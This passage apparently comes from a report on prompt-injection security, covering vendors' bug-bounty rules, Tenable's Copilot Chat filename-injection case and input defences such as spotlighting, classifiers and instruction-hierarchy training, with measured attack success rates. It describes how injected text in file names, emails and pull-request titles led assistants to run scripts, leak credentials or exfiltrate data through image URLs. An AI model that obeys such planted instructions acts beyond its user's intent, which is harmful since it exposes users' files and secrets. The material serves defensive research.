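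Vendors that accepted reports of AI vulnerabilities usually paid at least as much for them as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found public prices for AI vulnerabilities in 33 bounty programmes. Twenty used the same prices as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Microsoft's bug bar

Microsoft publishes a bug bar, a table its security staff use to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability and how severe it is. Microsoft defines prompt injection there as the ability to inject instructions that make a model produce unintended output with a specific security impact, and lists three impacts.

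- An attacker can steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction by the user. Microsoft rates this Critical, its highest level.
- An attacker can do the same things, but the user has to take part, for instance by clicking once or more. Microsoft rates this Important.
- An attacker can influence or manipulate the output.

EchoLeak fits the top row, and Microsoft rated it critical. The victim in Aim's demonstration had to ask Copilot a question, so Microsoft evidently doesn't count ordinary use of the assistant as interaction. The one-click attack that *Trust No AI* records would belong in the second row today.

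Microsoft's staff treat the table's ratings as guidelines and also consider how easy the attack is. If an attack requires the user to click once, the vulnerability's rating can drop from Critical to Important, although many employees click links in an assistant's answers without thinking.

The flour mill's price list, with its hidden line recommending the mill, is harder to classify. Its effect on the buyer's answer matches the last row. But Microsoft assesses content issues separately, ruling them in or out of scope without a severity rating, and one of its content categories is false or misleading content created to deceive. The hidden line could therefore go through either process, depending on whether the person reviewing the report sees an attack on the assistant or a bad answer.

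Microsoft does not regard extracting an assistant's system prompt as a vulnerability. This makes sense if the prompt contains nothing secret, since system prompts are poor protection for anything important. However, Microsoft rates obtaining another user's input as Important severity if the data is confidential.

### What Microsoft pays for

The rules for payment are separate. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, offers $250 to $30,000 for vulnerabilities in the consumer version of Copilot, available through a website, the Edge browser, Windows, a phone app, WhatsApp or Telegram. Researchers must test it with a personal account. The programme does not cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace product in which Aim found EchoLeak, but Microsoft may still pay for reports outside the programme under its standard award policy.

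Microsoft classes prompt injection under inference manipulation. It pays $2,000 to $8,000 for a Critical flaw in this category, depending on the quality of the report, and $1,250 to $4,000 for an Important one. It pays at most $1,000 for Moderate flaws and nothing for Low ones. Awards are higher for other categories, with up to $12,000 for information disclosure and up to $30,000 for code injection. If a report qualifies under more than one category, Microsoft pays only the highest award, so a finder whose injection leaks data has a financial reason to document the leak as carefully as the injection.

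Microsoft lists several exclusions that affect injection reports. It does not normally pay for:

- injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker;
- attempts to leak the system prompt;
- a model's pretence of having run code, when it ran nothing;
- flaws that need extensive or unlikely actions by the user;
- patterns for which Microsoft is already investigating broad mitigations.

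Microsoft's exclusion of attacks that users carry out on themselves is easy to defend, because these attacks harm nobody else and Microsoft would receive thousands of reports if it paid for them.

The exclusion for broad mitigations is more troubling. Microsoft has a good reason for it, because a single weakness can produce hundreds of variations, and paying for each would cost a lot without teaching its engineers much. However, the rules don't list the patterns Microsoft is working on. Since it has worked on defences against indirect injection for years, a strict reading could exclude almost any injection report, and researchers can't tell beforehand whether theirs is covered. The exclusion also gives researchers less reason to submit new variations just when engineers could use them to test the broader fix. Microsoft says it reviews every submission case by case, so the practical effect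 depends on how often it applies the exclusion.

### Google's rules

Google published criteria for AI vulnerability reports earlier than most vendors. Google (2023) accepted prompt injections that the victim could not see and that changed the state of the victim's account or property. It also accepted injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims. It excluded jailbreaks in the user's own session, as well as hallucinations.

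Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* contain the same criteria and explain why they appear in a programme for abuse. A security vulnerability requires a fix, but an abuse risk often comes with a useful feature that the company needs to protect without removing. Google based the programme's rewards, which went up to $13,337, on an attack's impact and probability. It considered an attack less probable if it required prior access to the victim's account or the victim was likely to notice.

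The main rule in the older criteria fitted actions better than theft. An assistant that reads someone's mail and sends a summary to a stranger has not obviously changed the state of the account, though a finder could rely on a general clause that admitted any valid security or abuse issue. In October 2025 Google launched a separate programme for AI flaws. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of its qualifying examples: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the theft of a summary of someone's email. SecurityWeek reports rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data.

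### OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI's position has changed since Piao and colleagues collected vendors' policies. In March, OpenAI (2026) announced a safety bounty that accepts reports of third-party prompt injection against its browser, ChatGPT Agent and similar products. The attacker's text must reliably lead the victim's agent to take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, researchers may target only their own test accounts.

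OpenAI is unusual in also setting a numerical threshold, requiring the behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Wu and colleagues' attack on email agents would have met this threshold, but the older attacks they compared it with would have fallen far short.

A threshold saves triage staff from chasing results that they may never see. But 50% is high for an attack that an outsider can repeat cheaply. Suppose an injected email works on one assistant in ten. If an attacker sends it to 20 employees whose assistants all read it, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

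1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

A company would want to know about that email, yet it falls far below the threshold.

OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts a tester must make, which affects the result. If an attack's true success rate is 60%, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a one-in-six chance of seeing fewer than five successes. Testers with results near the threshold need many more than ten attempts for a reliable estimate. OpenAI can also move a submission between its safety and security programmes, so a less reliable attack that exposes data may still be accepted, though OpenAI doesn't promise this in the announcement.

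### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's rules are the least explicit about prompt injection. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Read literally, these exclusions would rule out most prompt-injection research, though Anthropic gives a separate address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns.

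Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 no longer lists adversarial testing among its exclusions. It concentrates on infrastructure and code, and it still excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name. An injection that makes Claude leak a file takes effect through the model's response, but the harm is a conventional breach of security, so either reading is possible. (Researchers can apply to join a separate programme, which Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes.)

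Vendors have accepted more reports than their written policies suggest. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that all three companies paid for reports of prompt injections against their coding agents. A researcher named Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's security-review tool read the title, followed the instructions and posted secret credentials in a public comment. Someone who had read only the policy's exclusions might have decided not to report the flaw.

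Anthropic is clearer about Claude Code, its programming assistant. If a user switches on a mode that accepts edits automatically, the user is responsible for the consequences of those edits, even if other software later runs the edited files. Under Anthropic's documentation, users are also responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. Anthropic warns in its bounty policy that it is working on a general fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, so it will probably close new reports of that type as duplicates. This resembles Microsoft's exclusion for broad mitigations, but Anthropic names the pattern, so researchers can decide whether it is worth their time.

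These vendors would give different answers about the mill's price list. It might have qualified as a vulnerability under Google's older wording, since the buyer uses the response to choose a supplier. OpenAI looks for a harmful action or a leak, and the assistant neither took a harmful action nor leaked anything. Anthropic would probably call it a problem with the content of a response.

### A file name that gave instructions

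Published rules settle the easy cases. The security company Tenable describes a harder one in its advisory *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* (TRA-2025-53), which concerns a programming assistant from GitHub, a company Microsoft owns.

When a programmer opens a folder in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, Copilot Chat includes the names of the files there in its prompt. Tenable gave one file a name worded as a request for any AI assistant to open the file and follow the instructions inside. Those instructions were to run a setup script, which sent a file from the computer to an outside website. An attacker could place these files in a public project. The attack would work if someone copied the project, opened the folder, typed anything to the assistant, even a greeting, and approved the steps that needed approval.

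Tenable tested the attack with Copilot Chat in agent mode, in which the assistant can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The attack did not work every time. Tenable also tried a version with no setup script, in which the assistant itself sent data through a web request. An attacker could plant fewer files with this version, but the victim might have to approve more actions.

Tenable waited nearly three months for a decision. It first contacted GitHub on 9 July 2025, and GitHub replied that it accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. On 6 August Tenable noticed that Copilot Chat had become open source and that the project's security file directed vulnerability reports to Microsoft. It submitted the finding to Microsoft, which opened a case that day. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video, but Tenable did not see the requests until 4 September.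 It sent a video on 10 September.

On 3 October, 58 days after the submission, Microsoft replied that it did not consider this a security vulnerability. According to Tenable, Microsoft considered the behaviour consistent with the design of Workspace Trust, a Visual Studio Code feature that asks users whether they trust whoever wrote the files in a folder and restricts what can run if they don't. In its advisory, Tenable states that there will be no fix and rates the flaw medium severity.

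Microsoft then asked to see a draft of the publication. Tenable sent one on 20 October and mentioned that the attack had worked again that afternoon. In the last entry on Tenable's timeline, two days later, Microsoft replied that it was sharing the information with its engineers, so the refusal may not have been final.

### What counts as intended behaviour

Microsoft's position is partly persuasive. Code from a stranger was dangerous long before programmers had assistants, because a project's setup script can do anything its author likes once someone runs it. Workspace Trust makes the user decide at the start whether to accept that risk. If a programmer declares the folder safe and then approves a command to run its script, the result is much the same as if she had typed the command herself. Microsoft could block a file name that contains a malicious instruction, but an attacker would reword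 the instruction or put it in a file that the assistant had good reason to read.

The counterargument is that the programmer agreed to something narrower. She may have trusted the folder so that the editor's ordinary features would work, without expecting a file's name to direct her assistant. Programmers often open other people's projects just to read them. Tenable also points out that people in agent mode may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script looks normal in many projects. Approval requests offer less protection if the attacker can make the dangerous step look routine.

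Microsoft's refusal does not clearly follow from its own bug bar, which rates an injection as Important if it steals another user's data with some interaction by that user. Tenable's attack appears to fit that description. To refuse the report, Microsoft has to treat trusting a folder as more than ordinary user interaction. In effect, it treats a trusted folder's contents as being on the user's side of the security boundary, so the attack no longer involves an outsider.

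That rule is defensible for a script, since the user can choose not to run it. It works less well for the assistant, because nobody chooses which file names go into the prompt. In Guan's attack on Anthropic's tool, by comparison, the text came from a stranger and no one had declared it trustworthy, so it would be much harder to reject the report on Microsoft's grounds.

A written rule could have prevented some of the disagreement. Researchers may dislike Anthropic's policy on automatically accepted edits just as much, but they can read it before starting. Anthropic also pays $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk. This would suit a case like Tenable's, because users would learn that trusting a folder also exposes their assistant to instructions in its file names, and the vendor would not have to admit a vulnerability or promise a patch.

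### "Vulnerability" or "flaw"

Tenable's case raises the question of who should decide what a product is meant to do. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose changing both what counts as a reportable flaw and who decides.

The CVE system defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee think this misses many failures of AI models, such as bias against a group. They propose the wider term "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour of a model outside the "defined intent and scope" of its design. The vendor would define the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for. The intent would include a statement of purpose and, where possible, measurable targets. The scope would list known problems that the vendor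 has no intention or ability to fix within a year.

A finder would submit examples of the behaviour and explain how they violate the card. The vendor would check whether the examples supported the claim, and then whether the behaviour was in scope and contrary to the stated intent. If the vendor refused the report for any reason, the finder could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could look at the vendor's confidential data without showing it to the finder, and could recognise the flaw over the vendor's objection. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue that a vendor should not decide alone, especially if nobody else can verify the problem. At present, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can do little except publish, as Tenable did.

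The new word "flaw" adds little when data is stolen. Piao and colleagues describe a view that an attack's result matters more than its mechanism, so a leak of sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. Their counts fit this view, since vendors readily accept AI problems that they can describe as unauthorised access. "Flaw" is more useful in the case of the mill's price list, where no data left the bakery but an assistant meant to compare suppliers fairly would have failed at its stated purpose.

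The wider definition also has a weakness, because the vendor writes the card. One of Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee's sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and puts prompt injection out of scope. That may be fair for a bare model that other companies will build into products, but the maker of an email assistant could copy the statement. The proposal would partly address this by bringing a purpose into scope once enough people use the model for it, even if the vendor had never listed it. Reading email would presumably qualify quickly, though the proposal does not set the number of users required.

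A card might still have changed Tenable's case. If GitHub's card had described Copilot Chat only as a tool that helps programmers with the code they are working on, obeying instructions in a file name would have been a flaw. GitHub could have avoided that finding by writing in the card that the assistant may follow instructions found anywhere in a trusted folder. The panel would then have had to side with Microsoft, but programmers could have read that warning before deciding what to trust.

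## How far can vendors stop injected instructions at the input?

When a vendor accepts a report of prompt injection, it has to decide which part of the product to change. The earliest place it can act is the input, before the model writes anything. The vendor can strip out text that people can't see, mark outside text so the model can tell it from the user's request, screen outside text with a classifier, or train the model to give that text less authority.

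Each of these makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none gives the guarantee that programmers have against SQL injection.

### Why nobody can escape a sentence

Parameterised queries are the modern defence against SQL injection, but an older one, escaping, shows more clearly why the lack of a fixed grammar is a problem for language models. In SQL, a quotation mark can end a piece of text, and the database may run whatever follows as a command. When a customer named O'Brien fills in a form, the program doubles the apostrophe so that the database treats it as part of the name. Escaping works because SQL's grammar is fixed. Only a few characters can end the text, and a program can neutralise them all without changing what the text means.

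English has no special characters that mark text as an instruction. A request to forward a file uses the same words and punctuation as a report that somebody forwarded one. Software could delete every verb that might form a command, but that would leave the assistant little to summarise.

David C is wary of deny-lists, which block phrases known from earlier attacks, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. He says SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases were already central to many websites, and that better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches as developers build language models into most applications.

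Escaping works for one small part of the input, the special markers that show a chat model where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. Developers train models on text containing these markers, so an outsider who puts them in an email can make part of it look like a new request from the user. Software can remove the markers because they form a short, fixed list. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a hacking competition in which the top-ranked teams often used such markers, and the organisers stripped them out in the second round. Attackers can still imitate the user in ordinary words, though, and Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that models rely more on such wording than on labels.

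Hines and colleagues compare prompt injection to a flaw in early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Engineers first gave the tones their own frequencies, which stopped accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to play the tones to make free long-distance calls. The lasting fix was to send control signals over a separate channel. They see no straightforward way to give current language models a separate channel, and they liken their own technique, spotlighting, to the separate frequencies.

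### Removing what readers can't see

To remove hidden text, software works out what a person would see in the email or file and passes only that to the model. Non-printing Unicode characters, which take up no space on the screen, are easy to remove because the program can check each character against a list. Text in the background colour is harder. White type is invisible on a white page but legible on a dark banner, so the program has to work out what is behind every word.

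Some invisible text serves a purpose, so removing it can make the assistant less useful. Persian and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters to control how letters join, and many emoji are several characters joined by an invisible one. Web pages include descriptions of images for blind readers. A spreadsheet's hidden columns may contain the figures the user is asking about. A vendor that deletes all of this will damage legitimate documents, but attackers can hide instructions in whatever it exempts.

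A sanitiser would have let through the mill's line in ordinary small print. It would also have let through one of the successful emails in the *LLMail-Inject* competition, a chatty note in which "Nate" asked whether the reader had remembered to send a confirmation and offered pizza and beer in return.

Removal forces the attacker to write something a human recipient might notice. That helps less with document assistants than elsewhere, because people use them partly to avoid reading everything themselves.

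### Spotlighting

Spotlighting has two steps. The product first changes the outside text in some recognisable way, then adds a description of the change to the system prompt, with an order not to follow any instructions in text that looks like that. Hines and colleagues describe three forms. Here is what each does to a line from a supplier's email:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No spotlighting | `Flour arrives Tuesday` |
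| Delimiting | `<<Flour arrives Tuesday>>` |
| Marking | `Flour^arrives^Tuesday` |
| Encoding | `RmxvdXIgYXJyaXZlcyBUdWVzZGF5` |

The last row uses base64, a standard way of rewriting data in letters, digits and a few symbols. Larger models can work with it directly.

In 2024, Hines and colleagues tested the technique on three OpenAI models. They generated 1,000 documents containing variations on a simple attack, an instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, attacks on a summarising task succeeded in 50% to 60% of cases. Adding a warning to the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiting halved the rate, marking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about a document, attacks succeeded in 8% of cases with marking and 1.8% with encoding.

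The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task entirely. If it wrote a proper summary and also mentioned the keyword, they counted the attack as a failure. That is reasonable for this experiment, and they report the same trends under a looser measure. But an attacker who wants to steal data would prefer the assistant to produce a normal summary as well, so that the victim notices nothing. The low success rates are therefore weak evidence about how often such attacks would work.

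Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the delimiter can type it to make the quotation appear to end. Marking has a similar weakness if the marker never changes, so they suggest choosing a new one at random for each request. An attacker has a 1 in *N*^*k* chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters from a set of *N*, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. However, an attacker who writes persuasively enough can still succeed without knowing the marker.

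Marking did not reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply, though GPT-4 handled most of the tests. Base64 also makes text a third longer, which raises vendors' processing costs. In *LLMail-Inject*, spotlighting stopped nearly all attacks on Microsoft's Phi-3 when the prompt contained many emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't handle the formatting. If so, it would also have been a poor assistant.

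Users sometimes want the assistant to follow a document's instructions, for instance to fill in a form according to the notes at the top. Ordering the model to ignore all instructions in marked text also prevents this. If the vendor relaxes the order, the model has to judge which instructions the user would approve of, and an attacker can try to influence that judgement.

### Screening with classifiers

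A classifier scores each piece of outside text by how closely it resembles an attack. The vendor picks a threshold, and the application blocks or otherwise handles any text that scores above it. Microsoft trains its classifier, Prompt Shields, on known injection techniques in several languages, updates it as new techniques appear, and offers it to customers for their own applications.

*LLMail-Inject* is the most informative public test of how far vendors can stop injected instructions at the input. Most of the organisers worked at Microsoft, and they built a simulated email assistant protected by one or more defences. Participants wrote emails to try to make the assistant send an unauthorised message. At the hardest level, the message had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defence they faced and which stages their email had passed, but they could not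 see the assistant's answer. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people made 461,640 attempts.

The researchers used two other detectors, TaskTracker and an "LLM judge". TaskTracker compares a model's internal signals before and after it processes the outside text, looking for a change of task. The LLM judge is a general language model prompted to spot injections. Afterwards, the researchers ran the detectors on every email that had made the assistant call its sending tool, and on 1,000 ordinary emails from Enron, an energy company whose staff correspondence became public.

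| Detector | Attacks caught, round one | Attacks caught, round two | False alarms on Enron emails | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield (first version) | 60.4% | 42.5% | 0% | 89 |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3 version) | 76.1% | 89.6% | 4.0% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% | 506 |

The catches and false alarms come from separate tests that may have used different thresholds, so each row only roughly describes one setting. The last column covers only round one and excludes teams that never succeeded. It also doesn't show the enormous variation among the teams that did.

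A newer version of Prompt Shield, Microsoft's production classifier, caught 67.8% of the first round's attacks and 48.7% of the second's. It was the weakest detector in Microsoft's own test, but the only one that raised no false alarms on real mail. Abdelnabi and colleagues attribute the misses to the many legitimate instructions in email, such as "please send the report". They think a better detector would check whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, and whether it fits what the user asked for. The LLM judge comes closer to doing this, but it costs much more to run.

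Cruder filters do worse. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested one that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. It catches attacks made of random-looking characters. But when the filter was set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack written in natural language still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

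### Why rare attacks make filters expensive

The false-alarm rate matters so much because poisoned documents are rare. Suppose a company's assistant handles a million documents, ten of which contain an injection, and its filter catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents. These numbers are invented and err in the filter's favor.

The filter would catch nine or ten of the poisoned documents. It would also flag 999,990 × 0.001, or about 1,000, of the clean ones. If *b* is the share of documents that are poisoned, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the probability that a flagged document is really poisoned is

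*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. For half of them to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 105,000. Even if the filter catches 95% of injected documents, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten gets through.

Prompt Shield raised no false alarms on 1,000 Enron emails, but this does not settle whether it could meet that standard. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.3%, or 3,000 per million emails, it would still have a 5% chance of raising none in a sample that size. The LLM judge's 5% false-alarm rate would mean 50,000 per million. When the researchers combined the detectors, flagging an email if any one of them did, the rate reached 10%, which they consider too high for a working product without further calibration.

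The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the flagged file. No security team wants to inspect 1,000 innocent files to find ten bad ones. But if the assistant leaves a flagged file out of its answer and tells the user, she can open the file herself, and one interruption per thousand documents may be tolerable. Leaving the file out without telling her would be worse, because she might assume the answer is complete.

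### Training models to rank instructions

The fourth measure trains the model itself to follow an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction should prevail when two conflict. In a document assistant, the vendor's standing instructions would come first, then the user's request, then anything in an email or web page. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising the ranking, and other recent work also traces the idea to them. In 2024 they trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicted a higher one.

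Shi and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, give a fuller account of how a vendor can train a model against injections.

1. They wrote a varied set of fictional conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and calendars and has access to private data.
2. Automated attackers produced many thousands of injections that made the model leak that data.
3. For each injection, the researchers produced a good response, in which the model does what the user asked and ignores the rest. They got these by adding a strong warning to the prompt, then used a second model to discard any response that didn't fit the user's request.
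4. They trained the Gemini model on the results, and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour without needing a model answer.

They report that such training need not noticeably reduce a model's performance on other tasks, contrary to a common belief in the field. They also found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, so a vendor can't rely on general improvements in models to solve the problem.

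Other methods may have drawbacks that their main score doesn't show. Instructional segment embeddings, for example, mark each token with its source. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this mainly changed how readily the model refused, and did less to improve its choice between conflicting instructions. A model that refuses more often will resist more attacks, but it will also refuse more legitimate work. The same experiments, which used five ranks of instruction instead of the usual three, found a trade-off between covering many kinds of conflict and handling a few well.

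Ranking works best when an injected instruction plainly conflicts with the user's. An attacker can avoid an obvious conflict by presenting the harmful action as a step the user's task requires. A model that has learned to put the user first may then take that step to help the user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful attack in which the injected text claimed that company policy required deleting a certain file whenever anyone rescheduled a meeting.

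### When attackers can adapt

Researchers have often tested input defences on a fixed collection of known attacks, and the defences do well on those tests. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead used adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or improves against a particular defence. They tested 12 published defences, some meant to stop jailbreaks and others injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the team achieved rates above 90% against most of them.

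For the defences that concern document assistants, they used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which a model reads messages and uses tools. Their automated attacker repeated one cycle. A language model proposed some injected text, the researchers' software ran it against the defended system and scored the outcome, and the attacker kept the most promising versions and revised them. It could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario. These are the results for two models, with spotlighting and four classifiers:

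| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
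| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios. A vendor that had run only the fixed attack could have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. PIGuard gave Gemini the most protection, but Gemini then completed barely half as many ordinary tasks as before.

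Training a model to resist injection worked no better on its own. The fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers had trained this way, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The fixed rate comes from one standard attack, while the adaptive rate is the share of scenarios in which the attacker found at least one working text in up to 800 attempts. Some of the gap between the two rates therefore comes from persistence alone. The attacker also received the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real outsider would rarely see. These conditions are fair for testing whether a defence can be broken, but the resulting rate doesn't measure how likely the next malicious email is to work.

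The gap also varies by model. Nasr and colleagues report in their summary that attacks on spotlighting succeed more than 95% of the time, but this holds for only three of the four models they tested, the exception being GPT-5 Mini. They believe a larger attack budget would break that model too, though they did not show it.

People were more effective than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the participants attempted, while each scenario had at least one participant who succeeded.

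Shi and colleagues found a smaller difference when they tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against three automated attacks. Adapting the attack to the defence did at least as well as not adapting it in 16 of the 24 combinations. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defended model gave the search poor feedback. The unadapted attacks were already strong because the researchers had optimised them against the same model without its defence. Four of the defences altered the prompt, and three of these, including spotlighting, were only marginally successful. The fourth, a warning after the outside text not to reveal private information, worked better, but it would also hinder users who want the assistant to send their details to someone they trust.

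The 2026 revision of *LLMail-Inject* adds results for newer models. When the researchers replayed attacks from the competition, 22.8% succeeded against GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high. Earlier tests on fixed agent benchmarks had put that model's rate at 0.2% or less. The replayed attacks were also fixed, and nobody had adapted them to GPT-5, so the difference comes from the variety of attacks hundreds of people had written. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to write 500 new attacks based on the competition's successful techniques. Ten worked against GPT-5.2, and 90 worked against the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The researchers did not try to improve the failed attacks, so these rates of 2% and 18% are a starting point for an attacker rather than an upper limit.

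### Do layers raise the attacker's cost?

Vendors don't usually claim that any of these measures is enough. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to combine several defences. Shi and colleagues also recommend defence in depth. The argument is that an attacker has to write a single text that gets past every layer, which becomes harder with each layer added.

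*LLMail-Inject* supports this argument. In the first round, emails that evaded detection made the assistant call its sending tool about 4% of the time, compared with about 19% for emails that a detector caught. Blunt instructions worked better on the model but were easier to spot, so attackers had to use less effective instructions to get past the filter. At the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat Prompt Shield alone and 53% beat spotlighting alone, but only 17% beat all the defences together. In the second round, no team beat the full set on that model.

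Combining detectors also catches more than any one of them does. Prompt Shield missed 39.6% of the first round's working attacks, and one version of TaskTracker missed 23.9%. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss

0.396 × 0.239 ≈ 9.5%

The measured figure was 11%, which is close. The same calculation for four detectors, including the LLM judge, predicts that about two of the 25,323 attacks would escape them all, but about 50 did. Most attacks that get past one detector don't get past another, but a small number get past all four, and a determined attacker will look for those and reuse them.

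Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical of layered defences, because their attacks got through even when they combined several filters. They accept, though, that detectors stop some unsophisticated attackers and are easy to install. The two sets of results are compatible, because the competition's defences included an LLM judge and TaskTracker, which are stronger than the small classifiers that Nasr and colleagues tested, and its participants got less feedback. The second round also lasted only five weeks and used the two simpler ways of retrieving emails. It changed several defences at once, so nobody can tell which change stopped the attacks.

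Whether making attacks harder deters anyone depends on how hard they were to begin with. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to build a highly effective attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before success rose from 13 with no defence to 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker who wants one company's merger plans will hardly notice the difference. The judge's average of 506 attempts is a more serious obstacle to someone working by hand, but much less so to an attacker using software.

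Those attempts could still reveal the attacker. David C recommends that developers log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack before it works. A careful attacker would practise on his own account, where the target company's staff would not see the attempts. But the vendor runs the service for both the attacker and the company, and could notice one account receiving hundreds of slightly different emails that all try to make the assistant send something.

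## What do blocked exits, narrower permissions and user confirmation add?

A patient attacker will sometimes get an instruction past every filter and have the model follow it. Microsoft designs its products on that assumption, so that a successful injection does not have to harm the customer. The company compares this approach to how modern software handles memory errors. Programmers still make these errors, but protections around the program make them hard to exploit.

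Most of these protections work outside the model. Ordinary software controls whether an image loads, a file opens or an email goes out, and it applies the same rule however persuasive the attacker's text is. This makes these protections more reliable than a classifier, but each rule covers only one kind of harm.

### Closing the exits

In 2024, GitHub Copilot Chat could display images in its answers and read the user's private code alongside text from strangers. An injection could therefore make it display an image whose web address contained some of that code. GitHub fixed this by no longer displaying images from untrusted domains, according to Willison (2024), in *GitHub Copilot Chat*. The model could still follow the injected text and write out the address, but the user's browser would not fetch the image. Microsoft closed this exit in its own products after the researcher Johann Rehberger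 reported an image leak, and took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

A single image can leak enough data to do damage, because its web address can carry stolen text. If an attacker encodes the text in an alphabet of 64 characters, each character carries six bits, so 1,000 characters of the address hold 750 bytes, enough for a password and a paragraph of a contract.

A vendor can enforce the rule in two places. Software can remove forbidden addresses from the answer before the product displays it, but it has to recognise every way of writing an image, and EchoLeak used one that Copilot's filter missed. With a content security policy, the browser later blocks images, scripts and other content from any site not on the page's list, whatever format the answer used.

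The policy covers what a page loads but not where a clicked link leads, so links need their own rule. The browser also checks only the addresses it contacts itself. In EchoLeak, data could still leave through the permitted Teams service because that service contacted the attacker from Microsoft's server, where the page's policy has no effect. If the service had instead redirected the browser to the attacker's site, the browser would have checked the new domain and blocked the request.

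Anyone adding a domain to the list of trusted domains has to check whether any service there fetches URLs on request, and whether outsiders can open accounts there and see who loads their files. This is hard for a large company because a team that adds a preview feature to one of its many services may not know that an AI assistant's policy allows the whole domain.

Assistants that can run code give data another way out. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an assistant that answers questions from a company database and writes Python programs to analyse the results. An instruction planted in the database could make it write a program that sends the data to an outside server. They recommend running such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that allows only the necessary network connections, and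 believe this would not make the assistant less useful. The program can still put data into its output, so the display needs its own controls.

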